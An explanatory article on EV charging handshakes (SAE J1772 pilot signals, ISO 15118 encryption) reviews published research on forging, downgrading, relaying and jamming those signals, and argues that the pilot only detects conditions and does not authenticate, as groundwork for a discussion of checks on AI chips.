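# Spoofed EV charging signals and what they imply for off switches and location checks on AI chips

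## How do a car and a charger agree to start charging, and what would count as authentication?

An electric car and its charger use a few voltages, resistances and pulses on two thin wires to agree whether power may flow, and researchers have forged those signals. Governments and researchers have proposed location checks, remote off switches and signed usage reports for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Export rules limit who may buy the most capable of these chips, but a buyer can resell a chip or ship it to another country, so governments want checks that still work after the sale. The question is whether such checks would fail as the charging signals did.

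### The charging sequence

In North America, the rules for the exchange come from SAE J1772, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The international standard IEC 61851 and China's GB/T 18487 use the same main signal, though the plugs differ. The simplest case is charging with alternating current (AC), at home or at a slow public post. In that case, the converter is inside the car rather than in the box on the wall. *An Electric Vehicle Charging Standards Guidebook for North America* (2024), a handbook for designers from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes the box as "a safety device and switch", though people commonly call it the charger.

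Besides the pins for power and earth, the plug has two signal pins. One belongs to the proximity line, which the car uses to detect the plug. The car applies a small voltage to this line, and a resistor in the plug lowers the voltage when the plug is inserted. Chinese standards call the line charging confirmation, or CC. According to Texas Instruments' *Electric Vehicle Supply Equipment Front-End Controller Reference Design* (2025), a guide for companies that build chargers, the line's main purpose is to stop a driver from pulling away with the cable attached. On the detachable cables common in Europe, the same resistor also indicates how much current the cable can carry.

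EPRI distinguishes between two mechanical parts that then hold the plug in place, the latch and the lock. The latch is a tooth on the plug that hooks into the car's inlet, and the user releases it with a thumb button. The lock is a pin on the car's side that traps the tooth so the button can't release it. SAE J1772 makes the lock optional for AC charging and mandatory for fast charging with direct current (DC), where pulling the plug while current is flowing would be dangerous. SAE J3400, the newer standard based on Tesla's connector, has no thumb button and requires a lock for every kind of charging.

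The other signal pin carries the control pilot, the wire on which charger and car signal readiness and the permitted current. The charger puts 12 volts on this wire through a resistor of its own. With nothing plugged in, the charger measures the full 12 volts. When a car connects a resistor between the wire and earth, a little current flows, part of the voltage drops inside the charger, and the reading falls to 9 volts. To ask for power, the car switches in a second resistor beside the first, and the reading falls to 6. The standard assigns a letter to each level:

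| State | Voltage on the control pilot | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 V, steady | No car connected |
| B1 | 9 V, steady | Car connected, charger not ready to supply power |
| B2 | 9 V, pulsing down to −12 V | Car connected, charger ready |
| C | 6 V, pulsing down to −12 V | Car charging |
| D | 3 V, pulsing down to −12 V | Car charging, ventilation required |
| E | 0 V | No power, or an error |
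| F | −12 V, steady | Charger fault |

A normal session runs from state A through B1 and B2 to C. The charger moves the session from B1 to B2 by replacing the steady voltage with a 1 kHz square wave. The car then moves it to C to request power. The charger responds by closing its contactor, a heavy relay in the power line, and mains voltage reaches the car. Texas Instruments says the relay closes earlier, in B2, but in the usual account of SAE J1772 the power pins have no voltage until the car has requested power.

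One wire thus carries information in both directions at once. The height of the pulses tells the charger what the car wants, and their width tells the car how much current it may draw. The measure of width is the duty cycle, the share of each pulse period for which the signal is high. Between 10 and 85 percent, the permitted current in amperes is 0.6 times the percentage. At a duty cycle of 50 percent, each pulse is high for half a millisecond out of one millisecond, and the car may draw

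0.6 × 50 = 30 amperes,

which on a 240-volt supply is 7.2 kilowatts. Above 85 percent a steeper rule applies: subtract 64 from the percentage and multiply by 2.5, so that 90 percent means 65 amperes and 96 percent means 80. A duty cycle of 5 percent stands for no current at all. It tells the car that the charger wants to continue over a digital link.

One published figure does not fit this rule. *Physical-Layer Signal Injection Attacks on EV Charging Ports* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives 32 amperes for a duty cycle of 50 percent, while two Texas Instruments guides (2022, 2025) give 30. *ChargeX* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a security study of SAE J1772, also gives 30, and puts 32 amperes at 53.3 percent. Shi and colleagues' second example, 51 amperes at 85 percent, fits the standard formula, so the 32 looks like a mistake or a rounding to a common charger size. They also describe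 the charging states differently from SAE J1772. They use state D for a fault, whereas the standard uses it for charging with ventilation and keeps E and F for errors. They have the car producing the 1 kHz pulse in state C, whereas in the standard the charger produces it throughout and the car only changes its height. These differences don't undermine their experiments, which rest on measurements of real equipment, but the standard's version is the one to use for working out which side is sending a signal to the other.

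The duty cycle encodes the maximum current a car may draw. The car may draw less, for instance because its battery is nearly full. Argonne National Laboratory's *PEV Charging Response Characterization for Grid Integration* (2025) tested how closely cars keep to this limit, using cars of 25 makes from model years 2013 to 2025 and a charger that could set the duty cycle precisely. Every car responded when the limit changed, though with differing speed and accuracy. The paper also states that an AC charger can do four things to a session, which are to start it, stop it, raise the current limit or lower it, and that it can do them only by changing the signal on the control pilot.

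To end the session, the driver presses the thumb button, which changes the resistance on the proximity line, and the car stops drawing current. As the plug comes out, the control pilot pin loses contact first because it is shorter than the others. The charger's reading returns to 12 volts and the contactor opens before the power pins separate, which prevents an arc.

### Interlock, payment and digital layer

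Everything in this sequence serves safety. The control pilot is an interlock, a device that keeps a machine from running until some physical condition holds. Here it controls mains electricity outdoors, where people may be standing in the rain. IEC's *Pilot function through a control pilot circuit using PWM (pulse width modulation)* (2013), a now-lapsed specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission, calls the pilot "a control mechanism for the supply of electrical energy" to electric vehicles. According to a short overview by Texas Instruments, the pilot verifies that a car is present and connected, permits the supply to switch on and off, transmits the charger's current rating, monitors the earth connection and establishes whether the car needs ventilation. The live wires of a public charging station stay inactive until the pilot circuit closes, as the trade magazine Electronic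 Design explains.

The car's side of the pilot circuit contains a diode, a part that lets current through in one direction only, which helps the charger detect accidental connections. The diode leaves the negative half of each pulse untouched, so the charger should still measure −12 volts there. Wet pins or a stray finger would conduct both ways and pull the negative half towards zero, and the charger can cut the power when it detects this. The test cannot distinguish a car from a circuit built to imitate one, because that circuit can also contain a diode.

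Payment is a separate matter between the customer and the station's operator. The customer taps a card or starts the session in an app. The charger can wait in state B1 until the operator's computer approves the purchase, and then it turns on its pulse. The card identifies an account but not the car or whatever else is connected to the cable, and the control pilot carries no account information. A private charger at home usually has no payment step.

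The third element is an exchange of digital messages under ISO 15118, an international standard for communication between cars and charging stations. Modems at both ends superimpose high-frequency signals on the control pilot, so the messages travel over the same wire as the pulses. They carry battery voltage, current limits and charging states, and the standard provides for encryption and authentication. DC charging needs a digital link of this kind because the converter is in the station and has to adjust continuously to what the battery needs. CHAdeMO, from Japan, and the Chinese DC standard use a different digital link, the CAN bus, which is also common in car electronics. For AC charging the digital layer is optional, and EPRI knew of no car or charger that would charge with AC over the digital layer alone. Of the requirements EPRI counted for AC chargers in SAE J1772, 61 concern the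 basic signals and two concern digital communication.

The digital layer also depends on the pilot signal, because the charger must first detect the plug at 9 volts and send the 5 percent pulse before any message can pass. Shi and colleagues point out that cars that lock the plug do so as soon as the proximity line shows the right resistance, before any digital authentication has begun.

### What authentication requires

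Authentication is proof that a message comes from its stated sender. For example, the chip in a bank card holds a secret key, a long number that never leaves the card. When the customer pays, the terminal generates a fresh random number and sends it to the card. The chip computes a signature from this number and the secret key, and sends the signature back. The terminal checks it with the public key, a second number that is mathematically matched to the secret key but does not reveal it. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in any practical amount of time. The terminal knows which public key to use because the card also sends a certificate, a statement signed by the card's issuer that this public key belongs to this card.

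Engineers call this exchange challenge and response. One side sends a fresh random number, and the other answers in a way only the key holder can. If the terminal sent the same number every time, a thief could record one exchange and replay the signature without knowing the key. The magnetic stripe on older payment cards presented the same data at every swipe, so a copy worked as well as the original.

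ISO 15118 uses this kind of exchange for Plug and Charge, a feature that lets the car pay by itself. *Charge It to My Neighbor* (Löw, Hutzelmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps and an attack on them. The car sends its contract certificate, which ties a public key to a charging contract. The station replies with a challenge of random bytes. The car signs the challenge with its private key, the secret half of the pair, and the station checks the signature against the certificate. The signature proves that the private key for that contract was used in the session. Löw and colleagues note that most sessions still use the standard's other option, in which the driver pays at the station by card or a similar method.

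The control pilot has none of these parts. It holds no secret, because the voltages and the duty-cycle rule are in a published standard and are the same for every car and charger that follows it. In this respect it is weaker than a magnetic stripe, which at least differs from one card to the next. It also carries no identity. The charger reads anything between 5 and 7 volts as the 6-volt state, whatever produced the voltage. The charger also sends no challenge that would require a different answer each session, so 6 volts is the same message every time.

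The car is equally unable to check that the pulse on the wire came from the charger's own electronics, or that the duty cycle it measures is the one the charger sent. It adjusts its current to whatever signal arrives. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a lack of protection for authenticity in SAE J1772. Shi and colleagues call it "weak signal level authentication", in which resistance and duty cycle decide the charging state "without any cryptographic validation". Their description of the mechanism is right, but "weak" implies that some authentication takes place. By the ordinary definition none does, because the pilot only detects a condition.

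This design was reasonable for its original purpose. The first version of SAE J1772 with this signalling dates from 2001 and was meant to guard against faults, rain and forgetful drivers. The circuit needs no integrated chips and works from −40 to +85 °C. A vandal at an AC post of that period could end a session by pressing the thumb button, so a secret key on the pilot would have added little protection. Much more now depends on the same readings, including locks that hold the plug in the car. In an AC session at home, with no card and no digital layer, the car and charger use only the pilot and the proximity line to agree to start charging.

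## What happened when researchers forged the charging signals?

Three research groups have built devices that connect between the plug and the car and forge the control pilot, the proximity line or both. Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) tested one car in 2020. A group led from Michigan State University published its ChargeX attacks in 2023, and a group at Tsinghua University published the broadest set of tests in 2025. All three could stop a car from charging. They had less success forcing a car to charge, and none reported getting power without paying for it.

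### A study on one car

SwRI (2020) announced its tests in a November press release. The engineers used a J1772 Level 2 charger, the 208 to 240 volt type common in homes and car parks, and a car their division owned. They worked out how the signals behaved on both sides, then built a spoofing device from low-cost hardware and software. Security researchers call this a "man in the middle" because it sits between two parties and each takes its signals for the other's. According to SwRI's project summary, attackers regularly used this approach against data networks inside cars, but nobody had tested it on J1772.

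The engineers tried to slow the charging, block it and overcharge the battery. To slow it, the device signaled the smallest current the standard allows, 6 amperes, and SwRI's test car limited its charging to that level. At 240 volts that is 1.44 kW, a fifth of what a 30-ampere charger supplies.

The device blocked charging by sending a false proximity signal, and the car displayed "Not Able to Charge". Austin Dodson, the engineer who led the work, said the project "effectively tricked the test vehicle into thinking it was fully charged". According to the narrower account in the project summary, the car recognised that it was ready to charge and that a charger was plugged in, but still did not charge. That account fits the warning better.

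In the overcharging test, the device requested more power than the car could handle. The car's battery management system, which monitors the battery and disconnects it outside safe limits, detected the excess and ended the session. The display read "Problem Detected with Charging Station". SwRI counts this among three scenarios that it "successfully exercised", but the car simply stopped charging, as it had in the blocking test. SwRI warns that such attacks could damage a battery, but reports no damage.

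SwRI tested only one car and one type of charger, and does not report how many trials it ran. The slowed charging is still an important result, because the ChargeX group later failed to achieve it on a real car. SwRI has since turned to the digital link, and Shipman's *CAUTION* describes an exploit there against ISO 15118.

### A circuit inside an extension cable

SwRI's engineers had direct access to their own car and charger, while Zhou and colleagues considered how someone could do the same to a stranger. They assume an attacker who can walk up to a charger but cannot open it unnoticed. The attacker attaches an extension cable with a small circuit hidden inside it and hangs its plug where drivers expect to find the station's plug. The driver plugs in and leaves, so they miss any warning on the car's screen. At a house, the attacker would have to swap the owner's extension cable, which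 Zhou and colleagues admit is difficult when the charger is in a garage or a closed yard.

An attacker this close could instead damage the charger. Zhou and colleagues reply that cutting a live cable is dangerous and conspicuous, and that public chargers generally have no stop button or mains plug within reach. They overlook the thumb button on the plug, which ends an AC session if the car has not locked the plug. The hidden circuit therefore adds little for a single interruption, but it can interfere with one driver after another while the attacker is elsewhere.

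The researchers tested two home chargers and a public station from the American company ChargePoint, first with a simulated car in the laboratory and then with a 2020 Tesla Model 3 outdoors. They repeated each test at least three times and altered only the low-power pilot signal, to avoid damaging the equipment.

The researchers were able to stop the Tesla from charging with all three chargers. One version of the circuit gave the car and the charger different readings of the same wire, so they registered different charging states. The Tesla reported a communication error and stopped charging. It did not resume when the researchers restored a normal signal, and someone had to unplug and reconnect the cable. Zhou and colleagues think this is a safety feature. If the driver has walked away, a brief disturbance stops charging until they return.

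The researchers also forced a charger to supply power that the car had not requested. They pressed "stop charging" on the Tesla's screen, which put the car in state B (connected but not charging), and the screen then showed 2 volts and no current. When the circuit made the pilot read as state C, the screen showed 211 volts and 6 amperes, or about 1.27 kW, so the relay in the public station must have closed.

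Nobody measured where that power went. The screen showed a charging rate of 0 miles of range per hour, compared with 18 in a normal session. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the heater, the air conditioning or other components used the power while the battery management system protected the battery. They also consider that the battery might have been filling slowly, which might have become visible after half an hour or so, but they think the first explanation is more likely for a Tesla. Overcharging is therefore a conjecture in this work, and *Breaking the Charge* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version for the vehicle security symposium VehicleSec, still lists it as a potential consequence.

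Attempts to slow the charging succeeded only in the laboratory, with a simulated car. Two versions of the circuit lowered the current limit from 16 amperes to 10 and 11, but the real Tesla went into an error state both times. Zhou and colleagues say the attacks failed because their circuits were too simple, which is plausible because SwRI had already slowed a real car's charging with a more capable device. The abstract of the 2025 version no longer mentions attacks on the charging rate.

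All of these tests used AC charging. Zhou and colleagues expect DC charging to be vulnerable too, since it uses the same pilot signal, but they did not test it. They concede that forcing a charger to start might fail with DC, because a DC session requires a digital exchange before power can flow.

### Seven car models and 20 combinations

The Tsinghua work began with a demonstration at VehicleSec in February 2023. *Ransom Vehicle through Charging Pile* (Song, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used real cars and public chargers to show how an attacker could hold a car to ransom through its charging plug. ("Charging pile" is the usual Chinese-English term for a charger.) According to the slides, the attacker must first use a separate attack to take control of the charging process away from the owner.

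Shi and colleagues extended this to other standards in a June 2025 preprint. In 2026 the journal *Security and Safety* accepted a revised version by Shi, Song and colleagues, *Physical-Layer Exploits on EV Chargers*, which states several of the results more cautiously.

Both versions assume an attacker with brief access to a public charger, for example in a car park. The attacker fits a small device to the plug, which the group estimates takes less than 90 seconds, and leaves. The device stays dormant until the attacker triggers it by radio. The preprint compares this with the card skimmers that thieves attach to cash machines. The attacker needs no secret keys and does not change the charger's software. The wireless control described in the abstract has a range of about 15 metres, and every plug needs its own device, so this is very different from an attack over the internet.

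The abstract of both versions reports seven vulnerable standards used by 20 chargers. Neither version lists the 20 chargers. The table of results does have 20 rows, but each row is a combination of a car model and a charging port. The seven models are the Tesla Model S, Model 3 and Model Y, the Volkswagen ID.4, the Roewe RX5, the Arcfox αS and the Li Auto L7. Elsewhere the text speaks of six standards, and the preprint's list of the six leaves out SAE J1772, which is in the table, so seven appears to be the right number. Grouped by port, the results are as follows:

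| Charging port | Combinations tested | Session stopped | Plug locked in place | Pilot forged | Possible access to the car's internal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACS (Tesla's connector, now SAE J3400) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SAE J1772 (North American, AC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CCS I (North American, AC and DC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IEC 62196 (European, AC) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| CCS II (European, AC and DC) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
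| GB/T 20234.2 (Chinese, AC) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GB/T 20234.3 (Chinese, DC) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** | **18** | **20** | **4** |

Each success in the table is a successful demonstration, but Shi and colleagues do not report the number of attempts. The table therefore shows how widely the attacks apply, but not how reliably they work. It lists five different ports for the Model S, and the revised version explains that rows for the same model reflect different ports, regions or configurations, so the rows do not correspond to 20 separate cars.

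The forged signals stopped charging on every combination tested. Stopping a session is the easiest effect to produce, because cars and chargers are built to cut the power when a reading looks abnormal. On the ID.4 and the Model S, a false reading on the proximity line ended the session at once. A forged pilot signal also halted charging. Shi and colleagues write that the forged pulse misled the charger, but under the standards the car reads the duty cycle, so the car may well have reacted instead.

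The column for the forged pilot is harder to interpret. Five of its 20 successes are on the Chinese DC plug, but the group's drawing of that plug shows no control pilot pin, so either the attack on those five used another line or the label is wrong. The effect is also less uniform than the column suggests. In the preprint, Shi and colleagues say that they could start or interrupt charging "in some cases", without naming them. In the revised results, they say that the attacks terminated or altered sessions, and they no longer report starting one. The group also tried to push a damaging current through the car by forging the pilot, but the battery management system prevented it, as it had in SwRI's test.

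Locking the plug in place worked on 18 of the 20 combinations. It failed on the CCS II versions of the Model 3 and the Li Auto L7, for reasons that are uncertain. Shi and colleagues say these ports lack a lock, but the Model Y's CCS II port did lock, and plugs are generally locked for DC charging.

The researchers used the lock to stage a ransom attack on an ID.4 at public chargers run by the Chinese operators TELD and Star Charge. Charging stops, the plug stays locked in the car, and the charger stops responding. A tag or sticker on the plug sends the driver's phone to a fake support page that demands payment to release the car. This is more serious than an interrupted session because the driver cannot leave. Neither version of the paper reports whether the researchers tried the manual release that many cars have for a stuck plug.

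Shi and colleagues found potential access to the car's internal network through the NACS ports of the Model S and Model Y and the Chinese DC ports of the Model S and ID.4. They found none through J1772 or CCS. The Chinese DC standard already uses a CAN bus between car and charger, so reaching those wires is not in itself an intrusion. The danger depends on whether the car separates them from the network that controls the battery and other critical parts. In the revised version of the paper, Shi and colleagues state this condition and add that their result applies to particular cars, not to everything built to the same standard.

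Shi and colleagues built their own battery controller from chips common in commercial electric cars and set it to stop charging at 40 °C. False messages exploited a software flaw in the controller, the cut-off failed, and the battery reached 56.47 °C. No production car overheated. The experiment shows what could happen if a car had both an exposed network and a similar flaw, but they did not demonstrate that combination in any car on sale.

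The researchers reported their findings to China's national vulnerability database between March and May 2025. The database acknowledged the reports, and the revised version of the paper lists every fix as pending. The makers named in the reports include BYD, XPeng, Zeekr and Dongfeng, none of which appears in the paper's table of results. Arcfox appears in both, but the report on network access lists it as affected, while the table shows no access on the Arcfox αS. Two of the reports concern another effect, in which a false proximity reading switches a car into discharge mode and drains its battery, but neither version of the paper describes an experiment that measured this.

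### Did anyone bypass authentication?

The preprint's subtitle is *Bypassing Authentication via Electrical-Level Exploits*. The revised version changes it to *Authentication and Systemic Protocol Weaknesses*, which drops the claim of a bypass. The change fits the evidence. Bypassing authentication usually means obtaining something that an identity check should have refused, such as power on someone else's account.

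Shi and colleagues describe a sequence in which the plug reading comes first, followed by "higher-level digital or networked authentication (if present)" before any current flows. Someone who forges the plug reading at a public charger has therefore only reached the point where the charger prompts for a card or an app, as any customer does by plugging in.

Most of the results are denial of service, meaning that the attack deprives a user of something they are entitled to. Examples include the stopped sessions in all three studies and the locked plugs. Several more ambitious attacks ended the same way. SwRI's overcharging test made the car disconnect, and ChargeX's attempt to slow the Tesla's charging put the car in an error state. A forged signal can easily trigger a safety response, which cuts the power.

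Fewer results show a changed charging state while power continued to flow. SwRI limited a car to 6 amperes. Zhou and colleagues made a public station supply power to a car in standby, and their case is better documented because they recorded the voltage and current before and after. The preprint's unnamed cases of starting a session may also belong here, but they are weak evidence. In the ChargeX test, the forged signal overrode the driver's instruction to stop, which is a failure of control because the station acted on a request the car had not made.

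Shi and colleagues could answer that a charger authenticates by reading resistance and voltage, so every forged reading bypasses authentication. That definition is broad enough to also count holding down a microwave oven's door switch as bypassing authentication.

None of the three groups showed that forged signals could get someone free power. Showing this would require a charger that requires payment, a measurement of the energy it delivered, and a record showing that nobody had authorised or paid for the session. Zhou and colleagues used a public station but report nothing about billing. If the station billed for the unwanted 1.27 kW, it probably billed whoever had opened the session, who in a real attack would be the victim. The financial fraud they envisage, which they did not test, would also harm the driver, because the attacker would slow the charging while the price stayed the same.

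One step in the ransom demonstration comes closest to involving a payment check. After stopping the driver's session, the attacker is supposed to replay recorded pilot signals to open a new charging order that looks valid. Shi and colleagues refer readers to their section on the internal network for details, but that section doesn't describe a charging order. The pilot carries no account information, so the operator could not use a recording of it to identify whom to bill. Their diagram labels this step "Attacker's Order" and also shows a phone app and the operator's server. If the attacker bought the second session through an app, the payment check worked.

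The battery drain described in the vulnerability reports would deprive the car's owner of energy but would not involve the charger's payment system. Shi and colleagues do not say that anyone collected the power. A device imitating a car could probably draw electricity from a home charger that has no payment step, but so could any real car that a stranger plugged in.

In one attack, the researchers recorded the radio command that a charging plug sends to open the lid over a car's charging port. Replaying the recording opened the lids of a Tesla Model S, a Tesla Model Y and a Volkswagen ID.4, which strangers normally can't open. The command was fixed and the same across the cars, so the attack didn't require stealing a secret. Opening the lid gave access to the port but didn't start charging.

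Unauthorised charging does occur through faults in other parts of the system. *Race to Charge* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports software bugs in charging infrastructure that let charging continue after a remote command to stop.

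## Why did the handshake fail, and does cryptography repair it?

The forged charging signals worked because cars and chargers accept the right reading from any source. Shi and colleagues express this in a formula for the voltage V that the charger measures on the signal wire:

V = V₀ × R_car / (R_charger + R_car)

Here V₀ is the charger's supply voltage, and the two resistances are on the charger's side and the car's side. The connected device contributes only R_car, so the charger cannot distinguish between two devices with the same resistance.

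The accepted ranges have to be wide because resistance changes with temperature, age and wear. Shi and colleagues' imitations missed the expected resistances by up to 4.5 percent and were still within the accepted ranges. Narrower ranges would reject more worn plugs and still accept a more careful imitation. Preventing imitation would require a secret key and a fresh challenge, which the handshake lacks.

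### Four ways a check can fail

Forging is only one way to defeat a check, and a secret key does not prevent the other three:

| Failure | What the attacker does | Example from charging | Effect of a secret key and a fresh challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging | Produces a false signal | False readings on the pilot and proximity line | Prevents it |
| Blocking | Suppresses a genuine signal | Radio interference that ends a fast-charging session | None |
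| Relaying | Passes on a genuine answer from elsewhere | A fake charger that makes a stranger's car approve a payment | None, unless the answer also names the intended recipient |
| Key copying | Steals the secret and uses it | A stolen charger certificate that works at other chargers | None until someone revokes the key |

Almost all the results from the pilot-line experiments involved forged signals. Authenticating the signals with a secret key would have done little to prevent the stopped sessions, because an attacker who can't forge an expected signal can block it instead, and a safe charger must then cut the power. Authentication would help more against the forced power and the locked plugs, though for the plugs the check would have to happen before the car engages its lock.

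### A circuit that responds differently at each frequency

Shi and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the existing wires. They add parts such as capacitors to the plug, so that its electrical response depends on the frequency of the test signal, and give the car a power source that varies this frequency. The car first makes the old fixed check, then compares the plug's response at changing frequencies with the expected response. A plain resistor fails the second check because it responds the same way at every frequency. The new parts fit inside the handle, so operators could keep the cable and the power electronics.

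In tests, a prototype detected 95 percent of attacks, gave false alarms in under 3 percent of cases and recovered in about 0.3 seconds. At those rates, one attack in 20 goes undetected, and a station with 100 honest sessions a day could have up to three false alarms. Shi and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran.

The design contains no secret key. Its changing frequency resembles a fresh challenge, but the response depends only on the parts in the plug, so anyone who uses the same parts gets the same response. Shi and colleagues call the changing values "infeasible to be forged", but they report no test against a copy of the new circuit. The circuit detects crude imitations, but it does not authenticate the plug by the usual definition.

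Because the charger also has to work with older equipment, it falls back on the old check and logs an alert if the second check is unavailable or inconclusive. In *DCeption*, Szakály, Martinovic and colleagues (2026) object to optional protections in general, because an attacker can pose as an old device that lacks them. They were writing about the digital link between car and charger, but the fallback in this circuit has the same weakness.

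### Certificates and encryption in ISO 15118

The digital layer can use secret keys. After the control pilot signals a digital session, the modems in the car and the charger pair with each other. The car then requests the charger's network address and indicates whether to use encryption. If both sides support it, they open a connection with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects websites. The charger presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides agree on temporary keys to encrypt and authenticate every later message, so an outsider can no longer read or alter a request for current.

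How much of this is compulsory depends on the edition of the standard. Szakály, Köhler and Martinovic (2024), in *Current Affairs*, compare the three versions in use:

| Standard | Published | TLS | Who proves their identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 70121 | 2012 | None | Nobody |
| ISO 15118-2 | 2014 | Optional, but Plug and Charge requires it | Charger |
| ISO 15118-20 | 2022 | Mandatory | Charger and car |

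The payment contract has its own certificate, which comes from a separate set of issuers. Under ISO 15118-2, a car can therefore prove which contract it is using without proving its own identity in the TLS connection.

The Oxford group built a portable device that imitates a car and used it to check how many chargers have these protections. They tested 325 fast chargers in Britain, Switzerland, Hungary and Croatia, all using the Combined Charging System (CCS), Europe's main system for DC charging. Only 12 percent offered TLS, and 6 percent did so as the standard requires. All of one manufacturer's tested chargers that offered TLS had the same certificate, which had expired in 2013, before the company built them. Every charger accepted unencrypted sessions, and none supported ISO 15118-20.

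A newer count covers Germany. Löw, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Analysis-Driven Methodology for Assessing Charging Station Cybersecurity*, started with a list of 40,949 CCS charging points from December 2025. They grouped the points by operator and manufacturer, tested a few stations from the larger groups, and assumed that the rest of each group behaved the same way. The tested groups contain 51.9 percent of the points, and 27.4 percent of those offer TLS. That amounts to

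0.519 × 0.274 = 14.2 percent

of all the points on the list. Most of the others are untested, and Löw and colleagues expect TLS to be rarer among the small operators they left out. The assumption about groups held at 16 stations run by three large operators. The German figure is higher than the Oxford one, but this does not show that adoption is growing, because the two studies covered different countries and chose their chargers differently.

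Chargers from the manufacturer Alpitronic offer TLS when the operators Aral or IONITY run them, but not when EnBW, Germany's largest operator, does, so the hardware is not the obstacle. Löw and colleagues blame the fees and effort that certificates involve. The Oxford group had found that one issuer's prices were €3,900 per company, plus €0.99 per charger each year. An operator with 1,000 chargers would pay €4,890 in the first year, which the group considered affordable. Both studies found that operators usually turn on TLS because they want to offer Plug and Charge. The lack of any other commercial reason explains the low use of TLS better than the fees do, though installing and renewing certificates also takes work.

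Since January 2026, new and renovated public chargers in the European Union have had to support ISO 15118. Charging sessions may still be unencrypted, because ISO 15118-2 makes TLS optional.

### The pairing step

The modems must pair before any of this encryption begins. Signals leak between neighbouring charging cables, so a car may receive replies from a charger it isn't plugged into. The pairing step, Signal Level Attenuation Characterization (SLAC), is meant to identify the charger it is plugged into. The car sends test signals, each charger reports how strongly it received them, and the car picks the one with the strongest reception. That charger then sends the key for the modem link unencrypted.

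The reported signal strength is again an unauthenticated reading, so anyone can forge it. SwRI (2025) connected a device to the signal line in a charging cable and answered the car with a fake measurement. The engineers tried this on simulators, then between real vehicles and charging stations. The car connected to their device, which gave them full control of the communication, so they could manipulate or halt charging. The attack also worked without a direct connection, but only in a simulation on a laboratory bench.

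The finding led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue an advisory on 30 October 2025. The advisory, *ICSA-25-303-01* (2025), rates the weakness 8.3 out of 10 for severity. CISA knew of no attacks that used it and noted that an attacker would have to be close by. NIST's entry in the US vulnerability database, *CVE-2025-12357* (2025), classifies the weakness as a failure to restrict a communication channel to its intended endpoints.

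In its reply, included in the advisory, the standards organisation ISO recommends TLS for all communication, as ISO 15118-20 requires. TLS would not fix the pairing itself, so an attacker could still get between the car and the charger, but they would see only encrypted messages and could not alter them unnoticed. They could still end the session by dropping messages. The modem standard includes a protected form of pairing, but CCS specifies the unprotected one.

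### Falling back to an unencrypted session

ISO's advice works only if at least one side refuses to continue without TLS. The car requests encryption in a message that is itself unencrypted and unsigned. In *DCeption*, Szakály and colleagues used this to deceive both sides by radio. They sent the car a reply that made the charger seem old and sent the charger a request that made the car seem old, and both accepted an unencrypted session.

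They did this with a commercial charger that supported Plug and Charge and a device that imitated a car. Their equipment worked about 1.5 metres from the cable and used a radio unit costing about $3,500, which they think a $400 model could replace.

Szakály and colleagues then tested two real cars on unencrypted connections. One car's dashboard showed more than 900 kW while the car was receiving about 40 kW. The other car's battery was nearly full when they raised its request for current, and for 17 seconds it received about twice the current it had originally requested. The charger then stopped, even though the digital messages reaching it had not changed. The researchers suggest that the car either disconnected its battery or signalled through the control pilot. If it used the pilot, the older interlock limited the harm from an attack on the digital link.

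CharIN, the industry association behind CCS, received the findings in November 2025 and circulated them to its members. The complete remedy is to abolish unencrypted sessions, but this would leave many older cars unable to charge, and Szakály and colleagues think it could take a decade. In the meantime, they propose sending the modem key over the control pilot through small variations in the 5 percent pulse. Older cars would still read the pulse as ordinary, and an attacker using only radio could not intercept the key. The proposal assumes that drivers would notice a device attached to the cable, but Shi and colleagues designed theirs to be nearly invisible.

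### Relayed answers and stolen certificates

Even a correct signature does not prove that the signer is at the charger. *Charge It to My Neighbor* shows how an attacker can exploit this in Plug and Charge. The attacker plugs a fake charging station into a parked car and connects their own car to a real station. When the real station sends a fresh challenge, the attacker relays it to the parked car, which signs it. The attacker returns the signature to the real station, which charges the attacker's car and bills the parked car's owner.

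The private key never leaves the parked car, and the challenge is new each time. The attack still works because the car signs only the random bytes, which don't identify the station. Löw and colleagues propose adding the station's identity to the signed data, so that a signature obtained by the fake station would fail at the real one. Timing offers less protection. The standard allows two seconds for a response, while a round trip over a mobile network usually takes less than a tenth of a second. A stricter limit would be hard to set because modems and controllers vary widely in speed.

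The fake station also needs a certificate that the parked car will accept. A browser rejects a certificate issued to a different site from the one it requested, but a car has no independent way to check which charger it is connected to, so it accepts any charger's certificate from an issuer it trusts. An attacker with one stolen certificate could therefore impersonate chargers in other countries and from other manufacturers. ISO 15118-20 makes the attack harder because the attacker would also need a certificate stolen from a car.

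Löw and colleagues demonstrated the relay with their own charging station, a simulated car and certificates they had created themselves. They didn't steal a certificate from a public charger or bill a real customer. They informed CharIN and several large manufacturers, and the manufacturers saw no need for immediate action. That response is defensible while few drivers use Plug and Charge, but the Oxford measurements showed that some manufacturers handled secrets carelessly. All the tested chargers from one manufacturer shared two certificates. Another manufacturer's chargers sent out the information needed to decrypt their sessions, unencrypted, because the company had left in a debugging feature by mistake.

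In *Current Affairs*, Szakály and colleagues suggest adding a charger's coordinates to its certificate so that a car could compare them with its own position from satellite navigation. A stolen certificate would then work only near the charger it came from. They also recommend that chargers supply recent proof that their certificates are still valid, which would help after someone discovered a theft.

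### Interference by radio

An attacker who only wants to stop charging needs no certificate or forged message. In *BROKENWIRE*, Köhler, Baker and colleagues (2022) interrupted CCS sessions by radio from outside the car. The charging cable acts as an antenna, and the modems on it wait when another device seems to be transmitting. A weak signal of the right form keeps them waiting until the session fails. In the laboratory, ordinary radio noise at 20 watts had no effect from a metre away, while this signal worked at less than a hundredth of a watt from ten metres.

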